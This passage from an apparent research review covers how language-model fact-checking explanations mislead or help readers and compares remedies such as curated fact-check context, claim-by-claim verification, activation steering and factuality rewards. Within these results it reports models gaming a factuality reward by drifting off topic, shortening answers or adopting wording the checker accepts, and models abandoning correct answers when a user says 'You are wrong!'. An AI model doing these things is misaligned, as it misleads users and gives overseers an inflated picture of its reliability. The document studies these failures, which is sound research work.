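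This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-4o stayed about as persuasive against the theories when it had to be accurate. The difference may be that there are plenty of true facts to use against a typical conspiracy theory, so a model can be both accurate and convincing. But a model pushed to produce more facts than it reliably knows will get some wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues' result does not show that the false claims were what persuaded people, because the same methods also produced more claims of every kind.

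Some evidence suggests that invented figures make arguments more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI debaters made up plausible statistics and changed more minds than standard human arguments did. But the AI debaters also adapted their arguments to each person, so the invented statistics may not account for the whole difference.

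### What decides whether an explanation helps

The results from Si and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Let q be the share of claims on which the model is right. Readers who see its explanations will then be right this often, in per cent:

87q + 35(1 − q)

If the model is right a fraction q of the time, readers who see only the claims will score 61q + 49(1 − q). Readers who see the explanations will do better than this if q is above 35 per cent. That threshold is low, but readers could instead have looked at the passages, which would give them 79q + 54(1 − q). The explanations beat the passages only if the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

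If a model is right about 95 per cent of claims, readers given its explanations would score 84 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for readers given passages. But accuracy varies with the kind of question. On Suzgun and colleagues' altered news questions, the best of four chatbots scored 70 per cent and the worst 19 per cent. A chatbot's explanations could therefore help on ordinary questions but do harm on those with a subtle false premise, and its replies might look equally convincing in both cases.

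The calculation is based on small groups and assumes that readers trust a model to the same degree whatever its accuracy, which may not be true. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rejected most of the wrong verdicts. The more often readers can recognise a wrong explanation, the less accurate the model has to be to do more good than harm. The net effect therefore depends on how often the model is right about the kind of claim in question and how well readers can tell when it is wrong. Evidence that readers can check immediately seems to help them recognise errors.

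It is unknown whether faithfulness also helps readers, because none of these experiments varied it. A direct test would show people the same verdicts and sources but vary whether the explanation reported what had led the model to its answer. Researchers would first need a reliable measure of faithfulness.

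## Ways to reduce hallucination in explanations

Explanations help readers more when the model is right more often, so one remedy is to give it better evidence. Other methods check an explanation after the model writes it, train the model differently or rearrange the answer. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single method eliminates hallucination, and they recommend combining methods that fail in different cases.

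### Supplying finished fact checks

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", its label for claims that are false and ridiculous. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict the ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models could also answer "Not enough information".

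Each model first saw only the claim and who had made it. In a second condition, it also received three, six or nine summaries of PolitiFact articles as evidence. GPT-3.5 had summarised about 24,000 of these articles, and a search program picked the summaries closest in meaning to the claim.

The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For any one rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of that rating that were right, and recall is the share of claims with that rating that the model found. F1 combines the two:

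F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. For example, when GPT-4o had both web search and the summaries, its precision for "Pants on Fire" was 1.00 and its recall was 0.64, so its F1 for that rating was 0.78. Its F1 for the other five ratings was between 0.91 and 0.97, so its macro F1 was 0.92.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With fact-check summaries |
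|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that o3-mini's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when it was given summaries. GPT-4o with search and summaries scored slightly higher. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models.

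The low scores in the first column partly reflect the rating scale. A model that calls a "Mostly false" claim "False" gets no credit, although that error would mislead few people. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70 per cent of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false.

The high scores in the last column have a more serious problem. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three for 96 per cent of claims. A model could therefore do well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models received the verdicts along with the evidence. A better test would give models the same summaries with the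 verdicts removed.

Web search offered the same advantage to a lesser degree. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46 per cent of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did worse with search than without it, cited a page in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers.

Looking up an existing fact-check is still useful when a claim is repeated, as political claims often are. It also takes little effort, because fact-checkers have already done the hard work. But if nobody has checked the claim, the database has no matching entry and the lookup doesn't help. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

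Ideally, a system would abstain when it found no matching entry, but the models in the study did this poorly. The right summary was missing for about 3 per cent of claims, yet the models answered "Not enough information" for roughly 10 per cent, so most of those abstentions were unnecessary. They also often gave a rating when the summary was missing, and a reader could not tell from the confident verdict whether the database covered the claim.

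### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Another method starts from the explanation that the model has written:

1. Split the explanation into atomic claims.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
4. Revise the explanation, and the verdict if necessary.

Splitting an explanation into claims is harder than it sounds. According to *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), an atomic claim should state one indivisible fact, keep the meaning of the original, be worth verifying and make sense without the surrounding text. *TriQua* (2026) adds that when a text reports an opinion, the claim to check is that someone holds that opinion. It does not count advice, or statements about what the model could not find, as claims.

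Suppose a post says that a city has closed its bridge because the bridge is about to collapse. A chatbot calls this false. It explains that the bridge opened in 1932, carries 9,000 vehicles a day, and closed on 3 March. It adds that the council ordered the closure for repainting and that an engineer had declared the bridge safe the day before the closure.

| Claim in the explanation | Evidence | Mark |
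|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | City archive | Supported |
| It carries 9,000 vehicles a day | Traffic survey | Supported |
| It closed on 3 March | Council notice | Supported |
| The council ordered the closure | Council notice | Supported |
| The reason was repainting | The notice says that inspectors found cracks | Contradicted |
| An engineer declared it safe on 2 March | None | Not found |

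Four of the explanation's six claims are supported, so it scores 67 per cent. But those four would be true whether or not the bridge was about to collapse, and the two unsupported claims were the chatbot's only grounds for calling the post false. If the opening year and the traffic figure had been the unsupported claims instead, the score would have been the same, but the chatbot would still have had grounds for its verdict.

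The score also doesn't distinguish between the two failures, which need different fixes. The claim about repainting is wrong, so the chatbot should replace it with the reason given in the notice. The engineer's statement may exist on a page that the search missed, so the chatbot should search again and drop the statement if it finds no source.

When a program revises the reply, it has to check whether the verdict follows from the remaining claims, or the revision could make matters worse. If it deletes the two failed claims and keeps the verdict, the score rises to 4/4, but the reply still calls the post false. A sound revision would change the verdict to "unproven" and explain that the council closed the bridge after finding cracks, but that no report says it is about to collapse.

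The score also depends on how the program splits the text into claims. *MedScore* (2025) warns that repeated claims can artificially raise or lower a score. Trivial claims can do the same. If the program also listed "The city has a bridge" and "The city has a council", the explanation would score 6/8, or 75 per cent, without being any better.

Claims can also lose their context. "An engineer declared it safe" might match a report about another bridge if the claim doesn't say what "it" is. *DnDScore* (2024) found that adding context changed whether some claims passed, but warns that repeating the same context in every claim can inflate the score. Leaving several facts together can cause a different error. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring mistake was to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.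 A checker might accept "The council closed the bridge on 3 March for repainting" because the notice confirms the date and the council's decision, even though it doesn't confirm the reason.

Even splitting a response perfectly into claims doesn't catch a half-truth whose individual claims are all true. The checks also take time. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report that VeriScore, a standard tool for these checks, took about two minutes per response. They cut this to less than five seconds by running many steps at once on 32 powerful graphics processors. They put the cost of human checking at about $4 per response.

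### Small programs that check claims

The third step needs a program that can compare a claim with a page. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one called FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters. (This is not the team that tested ChatGPT's explanations on 80 readers.) Given a document and a claim, FaithLens outputs an explanation and a judgment of whether the document supports the claim.

The team started with about 52,000 existing examples and had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write an explanation for each. They removed examples if the larger model gave the wrong label, if the explanation did not make the right label more probable, or if the example did not help with a varied set of other cases. This left 28,000 for training. They then used reinforcement learning, with one point for the right label, one for the right format, and one if the explanation led a weaker model to the right label.

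The table gives average macro F1 scores, out of 100, on 12 sets of test claims. The costs are for checking about 1,200 claims.

| Checker | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| MiniCheck, a specialised checker | 80.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The more important result is that FaithLens costs about 1/150 as much as GPT-5.2, so a company could afford to use it to check every claim in every answer.

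A score in the mid-80s still leaves many errors in a long explanation. If a checker judges 86 per cent of claims correctly and its errors are independent, it would judge all six claims about the bridge correctly only 40 per cent of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). Accuracy also varies with the material. On health answers, for example, Oumi's checking program rejected many statements that human coders accepted.

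FaithLens's explanations were less impressive than its labels. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gave them an average score of 90.4 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2's. The training reward for explanations doesn't test whether they report what led FaithLens to its answer. An explanation earns the reward if it leads a weaker model to the right label, which it might do just by asserting that label firmly.

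FaithLens has two other limits that matter for news. It answers only yes or no, so a claim that the document contradicts gets the same label as one that the document never mentions. It also doesn't check whether the document itself is true. If a planted article falsely says that Donald Trump died of rabies, FaithLens would probably label that claim as supported.

Si and colleagues also tested whether splitting claims before checking them would help. Splitting raised FaithLens's score by only 0.2 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by the same amount. Good checkers seem able to handle a whole statement at once. But a yes or no for the whole statement doesn't show which part failed, so splitting can still be useful when someone has to revise the text.

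### Tying the explanation to the verdict

A model can give the right verdict and then write an explanation that contradicts it. Kong and colleagues designed REFLEX to prevent this by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes.

In one method, researchers train a model on claims paired with verdicts and explanations written by people. They then compare its verdicts with those it gave before the training. Where the training corrected a wrong verdict, they assume the model learned to reason better. Where it made a correct verdict wrong, they assume it distorted something the model had already learned.

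From each group they calculate a direction, which is a pattern of change in the network's activity. They steer the model towards a direction of the first kind or away from one of the second, using whichever most increases the probability of the right verdict on examples whose correct verdict is known. Finally, they measure how closely the activity at each word matches the chosen direction, and cut passages where it mostly points the other way, because these are often padding.

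On RAW-FC, a set of claims from a professional fact-checking site, LLaMA-2 7B had a macro F1 of about 34 out of 100 before training. Ordinary training raised this to 60.6, and steering raised it to 65.0. The best competing method scored 61.2 after training on 32,240 explanations by ChatGPT, while steering used only 465 examples. ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated the steered explanations slightly less misleading than before (1.79 compared with 1.90).

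Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training. Steering also did much less for a newer model, Qwen-3 8B, which gained about one point at most. Qwen-3's best score on RAW-FC, 63.2, came from a version that had outside evidence and wrote no explanation. Applying steering directions from one set of claims to another raised LLaMA-2's score by up to 7.5 points but lowered Qwen-3's by up to 17.3.

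REFLEX does not need search, so it is fast and avoids planted pages. But it has no information about events after its training. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a model's knowledge may go out of date and suggest that editing the model's internal activity could correct this, but they did not test the idea on new events.

The method also measures and enforces agreement between the explanation and the verdict, not faithfulness in the sense used here. An explanation can agree with the verdict even if something other than its stated reasons produced that verdict. Agreement may do harm when the verdict is wrong, because it removes the mismatch that made readers wary in Danry and colleagues' experiment.

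### Rewarding supported claims

Developers can use a claim checker during training as well as afterwards. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that answered without web search. The model wrote several answers to each question, VeriScore checked their claims, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring answers more likely. In full, the reward was

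R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

- T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore found support for.
- B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.
- λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

The second and third terms are included because a model can raise the first without becoming more useful. An answer with one safe fact is easier to get right than one with 50. When the team trained the model only to imitate its own best-supported answers, the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

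A model can also drift off the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" and got a detailed, almost entirely true answer that was hardly about him. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

| What the reward included | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
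|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version rewarded for support and detail did best in the first two columns, but GPT-4o, the judge in the final tests, preferred its answers least often. When the reward also included relevance, the supported share still rose by 23 points and the answers compared well with the original model's, but nearly a third of the claims remained unsupported.

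The first term of the reward also affects when a model should guess. Suppose an answer has T claims, F of them supported, and the model could add another with probability p of being supported. The expected value of the first term rises if

(F + p)/(T + 2) > F/(T + 1)

which simplifies to p > F/(T + 1). For the explanation about the bridge, the threshold is 4/7, or 57 per cent, so the model should leave out a detail that is as likely to be wrong as right. But for a reply with no claims the threshold is zero. "I don't know" earns nothing from this term and any guess might earn something, which is the flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests. The relevance term could offset this, but only if the judge prefers an honest abstention to a plausible guess.

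Some of the gain may also come from the model learning to use wording that VeriScore accepts more easily, a risk that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores, although in different versions, and no people checked the results. A fairer test would use a checker built differently and have people read a sample of the answers.

Other teams have changed what they reward. To stop models from saying less, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage, the share of relevant true facts that the answer includes. It avoids the overhead of searching by using a checklist of facts the original model could already state correctly, so this method can't teach the model anything about new events.

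*KnowRL* (2025) and *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) apply the reward to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The first measures the share of facts in the reasoning that are supported. The second checks each sentence against evidence and gives a separate reward for a correct final answer. This could keep a model from justifying a correct verdict with invented reasons, like the imaginary treaty on black paint. But even supported reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

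### Arranging the answer and asking again

One change that needs no training is to open an answer with the verdict and how certain it is, so that readers don't have to search for the caveat. Meta AI put its caveat about the nonexistent *Le Point* report in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Answers that opened correctly did better in the NPR test that Huo describes, but the test did not measure what readers took away from them.

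A system can show the verdict at the top of an explanation but have the model write it only after working through the evidence. This can avoid a problem seen in GPT-4, which answered questions about prime numbers with "Yes" or "No" first and then justified wrong answers.

Quoting a source before drawing an inference from it may also help. In the bridge example, the answer would quote the council's sentence about cracks and then explain that cracks do not necessarily mean an imminent collapse. A simple program can check whether the quoted words occur on the page, which would have caught Perplexity's altered quotation from a trade union leader. This check would not catch a quotation that leaves out an important condition. Some readers who saw ChatGPT's arguments said that quotations made wrong explanations more convincing, so an unchecked quotation could do harm.

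A date beside every source would make some errors easy to spot. It would have shown readers that Copilot's news of a bird flu vaccine trial came from 2006. For a fast-changing figure, such as the number of people evacuated from Ksar el-Kebir, the answer needs to include the date of the count as well as the date of the page. These cases don't show how often readers would notice the dates.

Users can also ask the chatbot to look at the evidence again. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield describes more than a thousand tests of Google's AI Mode, which he graded with a program he had built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average. For checking claims, the most useful kind of follow-up asked for the evidence for and against them.

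In Caulfield's main example, a post blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. AI Mode's first answer largely restated the post. When he asked for the evidence on both sides, it added that one busy Saturday of ordinary play could bring in about $60,000, more than a league paid in a year. Many of the citations led to Reddit, and Caulfield advises readers to trace such a figure before sharing it. Asking for evidence straight away worked less well, because AI Mode then missed the context and gave an answer closer to advice on whether to go bowling.

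Huo quotes Caulfield's shorter version of this advice, which is to have the chatbot take a "second whack" at the question. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) describes another of Caulfield's examples, a photograph that AI Mode usually identified correctly but sometimes got wrong. The follow-up answer began without taking a side and ended with a firm conclusion.

Caulfield gives no figures, and his grading program may have favoured longer answers. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested a different kind of second request, one that expresses doubt. They gave four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, without web search, and then challenged every answer. The table shows how many answers were right.

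| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected six wrong answers but abandoned 72 right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled that question well enough, but gave up 93 right answers when told that it was wrong. In an earlier study, Dev, Panda and Shrivastava (2025) also found that telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again" over nine turns lowered its accuracy by about 10 per cent.

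These results are consistent with Caulfield's. A request for evidence gives a chatbot with search new material to read, while "Are you sure?" only hints that the user has doubts. None of these studies compared the two prompts on the same questions, and companies have since replaced most of the models. But a neutral request for evidence looks safer, and it also gives the user pages to open.

### Old claims, new claims and data voids

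How well each method works depends on what reliable information already exists. The ratings for abstention are based on the methods described earlier: answering twice, semantic entropy and training that rewards "I don't know".

| Method | Old claim, already checked | New claim, good reporting | New claim in a data void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of fact checks | Very effective | No entry yet | No entry |
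| Claim-by-claim checking | Effective, but slower than a lookup | Effective if the search finds the reporting | Finds nothing, or finds a planted page |
| REFLEX | Some help if training covered the subject | Little help, since it does not search | Little help |
| Training for supported claims | Fewer invented details | Should help a model that searches, but Chen and colleagues did not test one | May reduce invention, but adds no facts |
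| Asking for evidence | Likely to find the fact check | Likely to find more of the reporting | Returns the same few pages |
| Abstention | Withholds a known answer | Withholds an answer that a search could find | Usually the best reply |

Most of the news that people ask about falls in the middle column, where search quality matters most. If the search finds the council's notice, a claim checker can correct the explanation about the bridge within seconds.

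In a data void, there is no notice to find. On the evening of the closure, the only pages about the bridge might be the anonymous post and a few copies of it. A checker that compared the rumour with those pages would mark it as supported. Requiring two sources would not help if one had copied the other. More training could stop the model from inventing an engineer, but it would not supply the information about the cracks.

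Sometimes a related fact settles the question anyway. For example, news of Trump's activities would have settled the rabies story. But no related fact can settle a question about cracks that only the inspectors have seen.

A chatbot in that position should abstain but still say what it found. It could report that at 6 pm on 3 March it found only copies of one anonymous post, and that the council had not yet explained the closure. That is better than "I don't have any information", which some readers may take as a hint that the rumour is true. Developers would have to train models to answer this way and test whether they do.

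Someone still has to find out whether the bridge is safe. A reporter can call the council, ask for the inspection report and speak to an engineer. Searching existing pages can't replace this work. Once the reporter publishes the answers, chatbots can find them, and the claim moves to the middle column of the table.
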